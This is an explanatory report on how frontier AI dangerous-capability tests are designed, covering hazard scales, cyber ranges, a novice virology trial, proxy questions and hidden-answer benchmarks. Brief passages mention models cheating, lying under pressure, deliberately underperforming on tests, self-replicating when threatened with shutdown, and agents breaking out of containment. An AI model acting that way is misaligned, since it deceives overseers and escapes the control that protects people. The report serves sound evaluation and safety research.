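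### A government hazard scale and a limit on general ability

Two proposals from November 2026 would replace each company's own severity levels with common ones. The anonymous US policy document *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* calls for a common hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would write the scale and model it on the government's nuclear hazard categories and biosafety levels. They would have six months to publish the levels, the safeguards for each, and a plan for putting them into effect.

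The choice of domains would be fairly uncontroversial. Meta's new framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, and Anthropic's draft bill covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. Defining the levels would be harder, and the document leaves that to the agencies, with a request that they test the levels against real incidents. They could do this for the lower cyber levels, since AI agents have already broken into companies, but they would have no real incidents for the highest levels.

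*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in early December, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up an evaluation regime for advanced AI. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists ten gaps in the country's rules, and the first is the need to define harms and acceptable risks. Without agreed severity levels, a regulator would have to write its own or adopt a company's.

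The other proposal came on 30 November, when OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for shared limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue in it that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They propose a series of capability thresholds and would require a developer to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each one. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

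The hazard scale would measure whether a model could help with a particular catastrophe, while OpenAI's plan would measure how capable the model is overall. OpenAI would mainly use perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A limit on overall capability could catch dangers that nobody has listed, which matters because Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. But it could also miss a small model trained only for biology or hacking, which might be dangerous without being especially capable overall.

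OpenAI's first threshold would focus on monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour in a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat on this task" in its working notes is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing it down. Monitorability is a reasonable condition for further progress, since safeguards are hard to rely on when nobody can tell what a model is doing. But this threshold, too, would not establish how much damage the model could do.

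OpenAI gives no number for any threshold and expects that applying the standards will take some judgement. In a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Senator Bernie Sanders has instead proposed permanently banning any AI that exceeds a human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would then have to decide when improvements across a broad range of abilities had gone too far. Computers have beaten people at some tasks for decades, so "most functions" needs a list of functions and a pass mark for each. OpenAI would have much the same problem turning "relative to people" into a test.

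### The moving baseline

A level defined by uplift depends on the tools people already have, which improve over time. In the invented case in the table below, each year's new model helps more gangs succeed and becomes a free public tool the following year.

| Year | Success with the new model | Success with current public tools | Uplift over current tools | Uplift over year 1 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
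| 1 | 15% | 5% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 35% | 25% | 10 points | 30 points |
| 4 | 45% | 35% | 10 points | 40 points |

If the threshold is an uplift of 20 points over current tools, no model reaches it, even though a gang's chance of success rises from 5% to 45%. If the baseline stays fixed at year 1, the second model reaches the threshold. The second model also reaches an absolute threshold of 25% success, which testers can apply without a comparison group.

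A moving baseline can lower the level of a model that hasn't changed. The year 2 model gives an uplift of 10 points when it is new. By year 4 the public tools are better, so its uplift is negative.

There is a good argument for taking already available tools into account when assigning a model's severity level. If anyone can download an equally capable tool for free, restricting the model does little to protect targets such as hospitals, and it takes the model away from people with legitimate uses for it. Some companies have built this comparison into their levels. In the frameworks that METR compared, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Microsoft rated a model Low if it only repeated information that was already public.

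The argument is much weaker when developers supply the public tools. In the table, every company can truthfully report that its model adds only 10 points, even though together they have made attacks nine times as likely to succeed. Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this with fixed baselines, but a fixed baseline gets harder to test against every year. A volunteer in 2026 can't easily go back to the tools of 2021, because search engines now include AI answers and many people have already learned from chatbots. Testers can block those tools during the trial, but what volunteers have learned from them still raises the comparison group's success rate and makes the model's uplift look smaller than it is.

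An absolute level doesn't depend on public tools. Help Net Security paraphrases OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity as the ability to find unknown flaws in secure systems, or to carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. A model that can do this meets the definition no matter how many other models can do it too. But the level may eventually include every model on the market, and it would then no longer help decide which ones need special treatment. The meaning of "well-protected" can also change as defences improve, so the builder has to keep a fixed copy of the target network and record its date.

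A developer can use both measures if it applies them separately. It can assign the severity level by absolute ability, so that results stay comparable from year to year, and then consider what public tools can already do when it decides how strict the safeguards for that level should be. Outsiders can then see when it relaxes safeguards because public tools have caught up.

OpenAI's limit on general ability also has a moving baseline, because it would rise as human capabilities grow. People can already do more with AI systems than without them. If the standard counts what people can do with AI as human capability, each new model will raise the limit for the next one.

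## Choosing the tests and setting their difficulty

The hospital developer's definition of level 3 almost specifies the test. The developer could recruit 40 teams of three, give the model to half of them, and count how many teams in each group shut down a copy of the hospital's network within four weeks. That would occupy 120 people for a month, so a developer can't do it for every new model. A battery therefore starts with smaller, quicker tests, and the developer uses their results to decide which models need the larger ones.

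### From cheap tests to costly ones

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes four kinds of test. The cheapest is a set of questions that a model answers and a computer marks. The second is a long task for an agent, which is a model with software tools that it can use over many steps. The third is expert red-teaming, in which specialists work with a model to see how much dangerous help they can get out of it. The fourth and most expensive is a controlled trial, which compares people who have the model with people who don't.

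| Test | What a low result can justify | What a high result can justify | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated questions | Skipping the costlier tests, if the questions cover the danger well | More testing, but no claim yet about real attackers | Days to run; experts write the questions and marking guides |
| Agent tasks | The view that the model can't do the whole job alone, though it might still help a person | The view that it can do the job under conditions like those in the test | Months to build; hours or days per attempt |
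| Expert red-teaming | Little by itself, because experts usually try each scenario once | Precautionary safeguards, based on specific examples of dangerous help | One to several weeks of specialists' time |
| Controlled trial | The view that uplift is small for these people and tasks, if the trial is large enough | An estimate of how much the model helps | Weeks or months; many participants, plus a laboratory or practice network |

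AISI planned to use these tests in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or up to two weeks including checks and a report. If they showed a worrying improvement, testers would spend another week or two on manual work, including some red-teaming. A large jump in ability would lead to several weeks of full red-teaming and perhaps a human trial.

Running the cheap tests first works only if they rarely miss a dangerous model. A false alarm adds a few weeks of work, but after a miss nobody runs the later tests that would have caught the danger. AISI called it an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for results from the next. Builders can reduce the risk by setting the score that triggers further testing well below the level that worries them and accepting more false alarms. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers tend to do this.

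A low score is most useful on a rule-out test, where failure is evidence that a model has not reached a threshold. To design one, the builder looks for an ability the attack requires. For the hospital gang, that might be moving from one computer to the next. If neither the gang nor the model can do this, the attack fails, however good the model is at everything else. Passing the test shows only that the model has this ability, and the attack may require others that it lacks.

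The method fails if the test builder picks the wrong obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test that measures whether a model can generate ideas for new biological threats. A model that fails this test might still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested.

Red-teaming can catch some of these mistakes. AISI's experts sometimes follow a fixed scenario, checking how much the model helps at each step, and sometimes start with only a broad goal and see how far they get with the model's help. Results from a fixed scenario are easier to compare across models, but an expert with a broad goal may find a route to harm that the threat model left out.

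### Questions about virology

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A harmless question in the same style might show a dish of cells that have stopped growing, describe how they were kept, and ask for the most likely cause. Troubleshooting is a good subject because people usually learn it through practice, so a novice with a textbook would lack this knowledge.

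According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes tests of a language model called Beam, the full test has 279 questions. Beam's developers used the 107 that don't need images. Virology experts scored 21.1% on these, and Beam was among the highest-scoring models.

An expert score of 21.1% looks low, and a builder should find out why before using it as a threshold. The questions may be very hard, or they may fall outside the experts' specialities. Time limits, pay and access to search engines also affect human scores. A low expert score does leave room for the test to separate models that are better than experts. For example, a model that scored 42%, about twice the experts' score, would still get most of the questions wrong.

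The Frontier Model Forum describes expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. If a novice using the model still does much worse than an expert on key tasks, lack of expertise probably remains an obstacle. This argument can no longer rule out risk from the leading models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) that such models already outperform experts on tests of laboratory planning, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. A virology quiz can still rule out risk from a small or old model, but it can only show that a leading model needs a more expensive test.

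Even that use depends on running the whole test. The text-only version omits 62% of the questions, so it overstates the ability of a model that reads well but interprets pictures badly. Beam's developers therefore warn against treating their result as a score on the full test. They also used a newer test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which asks about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential as weapons. Its questions are closer to the threat, but they too measure what a model knows, not what a person could do with its help.

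### An attack on a simulated company

AISI's best-known agent task is The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model has to take over. The network has 4 subnetworks and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the task. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover getting in. It has to complete 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, ending with the theft of data from a protected database.

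The steps let testers give credit for partial progress. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If AISI had counted only finished attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that never got past the first step.

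A month later, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. This version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, luck may explain part of the improvement, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts (2 of 10 according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* later ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

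AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself once it had access to the network. AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against good defences, because The Last Ones had no defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In the hospital battery, this result would count towards level 3 but not level 4.

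AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way through. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The network separated the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol perfectly, but it can no longer separate the Astra models from each other by success rate. Testers can still compare their speed and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. The network took five months to build, at a cost far above these sums, and AISI got one round of results before it was too easy for the best models.

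Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and AISI had switched off one important Windows security feature for technical reasons. So the result doesn't show that these models can beat a well-run security team. In September, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security company Irregular, had found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets". The two findings may well be compatible, since the targets were different and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Builders should list which defences were running and which weren't, so that other people can interpret the result.

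### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could have dangerous uses. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly chose 77 to have access to AI models and the internet, while the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attended 37 sessions on average, so the trial took about 22,600 participant hours.

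The five tasks together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a common research virus as the product. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. With so few successes, this comparison provides very little evidence about whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

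The researchers therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not originally planned to do. The model estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 novices would complete some task without AI. The best estimate is that 28 would complete it with AI, but the interval runs from 15 to 52. AI could therefore lower the number who succeed or more than double it, and most developers would presumably call an increase that large meaningful uplift. If a severity level began at a doubling, nobody could tell from this trial whether the models had reached it. The trial is therefore equally weak evidence for and against the claim that AI gives novices meaningful help. It is better evidence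 against very large effects, such as a tripling of success on a typical task.

The group with AI did better on some of the smaller results. It was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded stages, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice might not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

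All of this concerns models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added in August. By December 2026 they were well behind the best models, so a developer can't use the result to clear a new model for release. The British government was already more worried in December 2025. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from its science and technology department (DSIT), says AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. It gives no success rates, so it is hard to compare with the trial.

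A trial can also overstate or understate the true risk. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But their participants had only four hours of training with AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a picture for the models to examine. Novices with more practice using AI might have got more help from it.

Because these trials are slow, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might run them periodically to measure the general level of risk, then relate the findings to particular models. For example, a developer might find that only models above a certain score on a cheaper test give novices substantial help. The developer would then have some evidence for using that score as a threshold, at least until people got better at using the models.

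### How builders set the difficulty

The threat model determines what kind of difficulty matters. Hacking contests, known as "capture the flag" because players search for a hidden piece of text, can be very hard without resembling a real attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI first adapted such public contests, then moved to its own simulated networks because the contests were too simple and included little defensive monitoring. The hospital developer's level 3 specifies year-old software, so the practice network should run it too. Adding an obscure puzzle would make the test harder but wouldn't improve it as a measure of level 3.

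The builder then needs a way to tell how hard each test is. Experts can rate it. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scale on which a newcomer to security research could solve a challenge rated below 4, while a challenge rated 9 or 10 needs the best people in the field. The raters divide an attack into steps and score each step for the skills it requires, such as finding flaws or avoiding detection. Where a step needs two skills, with scores of a and b, its difficulty is:

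ln(eᵃ + eᵇ − 1)

A step that combines two skills scoring 3.0 each therefore scores 3.7, not 6. The hardest skill largely determines the step's score, because each point on the scale represents a large increase in difficulty. Irregular combines the steps' scores in the same way, then adds at most two points for planning and coordinating the whole operation.

Irregular rated the difficulty of a published ten-step simulation of attacks by a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. The hardest step scored 3.4, in the easy band, but the whole operation scored 5.4, in the middle of the medium band. A test builder who looked only at the hardest step would have underestimated the operation's difficulty. Irregular tries to make the ratings consistent by describing what each score means and having a colleague review them, but they remain judgements about what people find difficult.

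Measuring difficulty by how long a task takes people makes it easier to compare across subjects. In an example testing protocol from 2024, METR proposed levels in which tasks take people four times as long as those at the level below. Level 0 covers tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and level 4 covers tasks of 4 to 16 hours, such as reproducing the results of a machine learning paper. However, AISI notes that AI fails at some tasks that people do quickly, while it easily completes others that people struggle with.

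Human completion times are scarcest for the longest tasks because experts' time is expensive. AISI timed people on just over a third of the short tasks in its cyber collection and estimated the rest. Only six of these tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. AISI therefore can't tell how much longer a task must be before the model starts to fail.

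Measured human success is the most direct guide to a test's difficulty, because it shows what the people in the threat model can already do. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 55.3% of novices without AI grew cells, but only 6.6% completed all three core tasks. The organisers had expected growing cells to be difficult, since people usually learn it from a mentor. Despite consulting experts and running pilot tests, they underestimated how hard the other two core tasks would be.

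AISI misjudged difficulty in the other direction. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Builders should probably expect errors of this size and try out each test before relying on it. For a human trial, they need tasks that a reasonable share of the comparison group can complete. If only one of 20 teams (5%) succeeds without the model, one more or one fewer success by chance would double that rate or reduce it to zero.

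The gaps in difficulty between tests matter too. A battery with only two networks, The Last Ones and Zero Energy, couldn't show how close a model that finishes the first is to solving the second. GPT-5.6 Sol led on The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra then solved every time. A network of intermediate difficulty might have given some warning. AISI may have results from such networks, since Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes it as saying that it built a series of harder networks, of which Zero Energy is the hardest.

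### Finding dangerous steps that no test covers

A simple way to find gaps is to list the steps in the threat model and write down which test covers each one. For the hospital battery, the list might look like this.

| What the gang has to do | Tests that cover it |
|---|---|
| Get in through faulty software | Flaw in a short program; flaw in a full-size program |
| Get in by deceiving staff | None |
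| Spread from machine to machine | Undefended network; defended network |
| Avoid detection | Defended network |
| Keep staff locked out for three days while they try to recover | None |

The developer would have to add two tests to fill gaps in the battery. In one, volunteers would receive simulated messages, because a model that writes very convincing messages to hospital staff could get the gang into the network even if it failed both tests on faulty software. In the other, staff would try to restore the network. AISI found that models' performance varies greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is poor evidence about another.

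The list is only as good as the threat model it is based on. Irregular tried to make its set of skills complete by reviewing documented attacks and comparing the set with existing lists. It chose six skills, including social engineering (manipulating people). It left out ordinary programming, because other tests cover it, and physical actions, because AI systems can't yet perform them. A builder who uses this set has to decide whether those omissions are safe for the threat in question.

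A test can also include a step without measuring it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, which AISI built to test attacks on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first. The result is almost no evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Zero Energy failed to test the earlier steps instead, because an error in its router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. Their perfect scores therefore don't show that they could have broken into those machines. AISI plans to start future attempts from two positions, one outside the network and one inside. Starting some attempts partway through an attack is a good general remedy, because models can then be tested on later steps even if they can't get past an earlier one.

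### Loss of control and automated research

Developers also test, mostly with agent tasks, whether a model could escape human control or carry out AI research by itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a self-replication test in which a model has to install a working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision. In one version, the model also faces the threat of shutdown. In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests for self-replication abilities. For AI research, the Frontier Model Forum cites METR's RE-Bench, which compares models with human experts on research engineering tasks.

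Some of these tests measure propensity instead of capability. Liu and colleagues, for example, check whether models lie under pressure or deliberately do badly on tests. Good results on such tests are weak evidence of how a model will behave in other settings. OpenAI added this caution when it revised Astra's system card in September 2026.

Tests with similar names can measure different things. Liu and colleagues' "uncontrolled AI R&D" includes whether an agent picks up unsafe habits as it adds to its own memory and tools, while RE-Bench measures how well a model does research. A model could be excellent at research without picking up bad habits, or pick them up while being poor at research, so two developers could both report results on "AI research" that can't be compared.

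Severity levels are harder to set for AI takeover and automated AI research than for hacking or biology, because nobody has seen an AI system take over the world or speed up AI research until people lost control of it. Criminals have attacked hospitals, so a test builder can study what the attackers had to do, and novices can try the same steps in a trial. In its 2024 protocol, METR listed unknowns including how autonomous systems would cause harm, which abilities they would need, and how society would respond. For automated research, it was unclear whether a few narrow skills would be enough to double the pace of progress or whether a model would have to do nearly everything.

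If a task takes an expert 16 hours, the test's builder knows roughly how demanding it is, but not whether a model that can do it is dangerous. METR suggested only one cautious limit, based on a score that converts a model's success on tasks of different lengths into hours of human work. It thought a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Mythos Preview has since completed cyber tasks that would take experts eight hours or more, so the leading models probably exceed this limit. METR gave no figure for where serious danger begins.

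METR suggested that a developer whose model crosses an early threshold should often pause and build better tests before taking expensive precautions against a danger that may not exist. That is sensible when the threshold is little more than a guess. But METR warned that the developer would be under intense pressure to build tests that would rate its model as safe.

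## Designing tests when the content is itself dangerous

The most direct way to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would be to ask it how and have an expert mark the answer. The test's builder would then have questions, an answer key and model transcripts that could all help an attacker. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) compares publishing such an answer key to publishing an "FAQ" on the subject.

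Test designers can replace dangerous questions with harmless ones, keep the real questions private, or run the whole test in a classified facility. Each option makes the test less realistic or makes the result harder for outsiders to check.

### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom, a philosopher, lists about thirty types, and most of them have little to do with weapons (one covers spoilers). Four matter for a test battery:

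- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Answer keys and transcripts are full of such details.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. A question can reveal an idea even if the answer stays secret, because a reader learns that an expert thought the method worth asking about.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing at a powerful option that is already public. An attacker has countless options to search through, and a list of the ones that worry experts shortens the search.
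- An enemy hazard arises when an opponent grows stronger by obtaining information, including information from our own research. A test that asks a model to design something new may produce a design that didn't exist before.

Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may conclude that the subject is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. He doesn't estimate how common the harms in his typology are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge, so the typology can help a test builder notice a hazard but not decide what to publish.

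### How information differs from explosives

Anyone who has read a test question about a weapon can copy it after the test, whereas a drum in one of the UN's explosives tests burns once and can hurt only the people nearby. Nobody can recall a leaked question, so test builders have to limit who sees each item before testing begins and guard old items as carefully as current ones. Volunteers in a laboratory trial also go home with new skills, which is a good reason to have them make a common research virus, as Hong and colleagues did, and not a dangerous one.

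Information in a test question adds danger only if it goes beyond what an attacker already knows or can easily find. An unpublished correction to a step found in every undergraduate textbook might add a lot, even though the step itself adds almost nothing. Reviewers therefore have to compare each question with public sources, and repeat the comparison as more becomes public. They also have to review the questions together, because a hundred facts from a hundred articles are more useful to an attacker in a single list.

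The UN can publish its test methods because publication doesn't change how a chemical behaves. A language model might behave differently once a test is published, because developers train models on text from the internet. The presence of test items or answers in a model's training data is called contamination. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models examined.

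Contamination normally makes a model look more capable than it is, which in a test of dangerous ability means a false alarm. Published questions can also lead to a miss, because a developer who wanted a low severity level could train its model to fail them without removing the rest of its dangerous knowledge. At least some of the questions that decide the level should therefore be new to the developer.

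Results can also be dangerous. If a developer reports that its model is the best available at one difficult step in making a weapon, attackers learn which model to steal or trick, and what to ask it. The builder should decide how much detail to report before seeing the results, when nobody yet has a reason to hide or advertise them.

### Hacking as a mixed case

A program that attacks a computer is information that people can easily copy. But testers can also run it on a practice machine and have a computer check whether the attack succeeded, so no expert has to write or read a dangerous answer. Checking a laboratory protocol this way would require a laboratory.

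*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, borrows part of this approach. One of its design principles is to have software, rather than human or AI graders, check the files an agent produces where possible. The stated reason is that this makes scores more reproducible, but it would also mean fewer people need to see the hazardous content.

Simulations can make cyber tests fairly realistic without endangering anyone. According to Anthropic, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to emulate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant and finished far faster than a human expert would have. Testing on a real plant would have better shown how operators respond, but a mistake could have affected a town's water.

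Cyber information can also become less dangerous. Once a software company fixes a flaw and its customers update, an attack that depends on the flaw is much less useful. The builder can then publish a test based on that flaw, although the skill it measures still works against other software. A test that asks models to find unknown flaws in real software creates a new hazard each time a model succeeds, so the builder needs to agree in advance on how to tell the software's maker. The builder also has to contain the agents physically or electronically during these tests, because secrecy doesn't stop them from breaking out into real systems, as agents have done before.

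Hacking tasks are also easier to vary than biology questions. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes tests of CWM, a coding model the company released for anyone to download. Meta used 40 public hacking challenges and 12 private templates, and could generate many versions of each template by rearranging the target program's memory. A model that had memorised the solution to one version would still have to adapt it to the next. CWM and three comparison models solved 7 to 11 of the public challenges and only 1 or 2 of the private templates. This gap doesn't show that the models had memorised public answers, because the private tasks required different skills.

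### Questions close to the danger

A proxy task is a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. The best-known set of proxy questions is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and cost more than $200,000 to develop (Li, Pan and colleagues, *The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024).

"The WMDP Benchmark" divides knowledge into three levels: general science, expert knowledge closely related to a weapon, and instructions for the weapon itself. Its questions cover only the middle level, testing precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. Reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program functions, is a precursor to finding flaws in it. A neighbouring question comes from the same area of chemistry as a dangerous one but leaves out the sensitive part. A component question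 covers one part of a cyberweapon without explaining how to combine the parts.

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The team immediately removed any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. Two more experts reviewed every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and the team took legal advice on US export controls.

WMDP's questions don't cover the weapons themselves, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. WMDP can therefore be used only to rule out dangerous capability.

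Li and colleagues also tested whether the proxy predicts knowledge of more sensitive material. They gave two models 122 biology questions that they had removed from the public set, and each model scored about the same on these as on the public ones. They then used unlearning, which alters a model so that it loses knowledge of a chosen subject, and each model's scores on both sets fell together. On the public biology questions, the larger model dropped from 76.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

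This evidence is useful but limited. With only 122 questions, chance can move a score by about 8 percentage points in either direction, and the experiment used two models that were modest even for 2024. It also compared one written exam with another, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. It adds that models can solve some tests on genetic sequences from simple statistics, such as a sequence's length, so a high score may not reflect an understanding of biology.

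WMDP has also become too easy. In Meta's tests, four models scored between 78.1% and 86.4% on its biology questions. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, scored 86.4% and 86.3%, but on the 101 text-only questions of the private Virology Capabilities Test they scored 27.3% and 40.7%. The private test revealed a difference in practical knowledge that WMDP's public questions did not, though the size of the difference is uncertain with so few questions.

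### Harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones

Another kind of proxy keeps the whole task but substitutes a less dangerous organism. For its BioProtocol Proxy test, Meta and outside experts chose 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones. The experts wrote 60 full procedures for obtaining, producing and scaling up each organism, including variants for different methods and conditions. They also wrote 400 questions in which a model must predict the next step, correct the order, or spot what is missing.

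For a second test, the BioKnowledge Proxy, experts listed the laboratory tasks an attacker would have to do at each stage of an attack. They matched these tasks to safer organisms and wrote questions about the practical know-how and troubleshooting involved.

These tests follow the threat model more closely than WMDP does, but the choice of organism can bias them. A model will do better on the proxy than it would on the dangerous organism if the harmless one is easier to grow or appears in more textbooks, and the proxy will understate the threat if the dangerous organism is better documented. AISI says builders need clear evidence and help from domain experts to show that a proxy is appropriate. Some of those experts must have dangerous knowledge about the organism that the proxy replaces.

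Meta kept both sets of questions private even though they concern harmless organisms. It groups them with its "high risk" tests because the procedures are deliberately similar to dangerous ones, and a reader who knew which organism each proxy stood for could work out the dangerous versions.

The format of the questions affects the scores too. The four models scored between 69.5% and 76.5% on the BioKnowledge questions with one correct answer, but between 28.7% and 42.2% on those with several. Guessing is much less likely to succeed when a model has to find every correct answer, so a pass mark set for one format can't be used for the other.

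### Private questions and hidden answers

Keeping test questions off the internet protects them from attackers and from accidental use in training, and it is becoming official practice. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST will grade models in selected areas on data exclusive to the platform. But as Trask and colleagues explain, an evaluator who tests a company's model over the internet sends every question to the company in readable form. If the company promises not to keep the questions, the evaluator has to trust that promise.

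Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own computers. Developers rarely allow it, because anyone with a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) has the whole model.

Bricman's proposal, hashmarking, publishes the questions but hides the answers. It depends on a hash, a string of characters that a computer can calculate from a text but can't practically turn back into the text. Websites check passwords in the same way. The procedure has four steps:

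1. Each expert writes questions, hashes the correct answers, and sends both to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each question to the other experts, who hash their own answers and return them.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes don't agree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with the hashed answers. A developer hashes its model's answers and counts the matches.

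When the answers are hashed, the auditor never sees them, and a developer can confirm only the answers its model already produces. But hashing makes the test much narrower. A one-letter difference produces a completely different hash, so every question needs a single exact answer, such as the standard name of a chemical. Graders can't give partial credit or accept any sensible explanation of why an experiment failed. This would exclude most troubleshooting questions, which are among the most useful in a biology battery.

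Attackers can also guess the answers. To slow them down, Bricman suggests a hash that takes an ordinary processor core about a minute to calculate. Checking a list of 10,000 possible answers would then take about a week on one core, but less than two hours on 100 cores. If attackers use a model to rank the most likely answers first, and the correct one is among the first 100, one core finds it in 100 minutes or less.

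The questions remain readable, which creates an attention hazard because they can point attackers to dangerous topics. Bricman suggests adding less sensitive questions as decoys, so that attackers waste effort on them, but this makes the overall score a worse measure of dangerous capability. If 10% of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% without getting any of them right, or 10% by getting only those right.

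Finally, a developer could lie about its score. Hashmarking suits a small laboratory that wants to know what its own model can do, but it gives a regulator little protection against a company that wants a low classification.

### Tests in secure hardware

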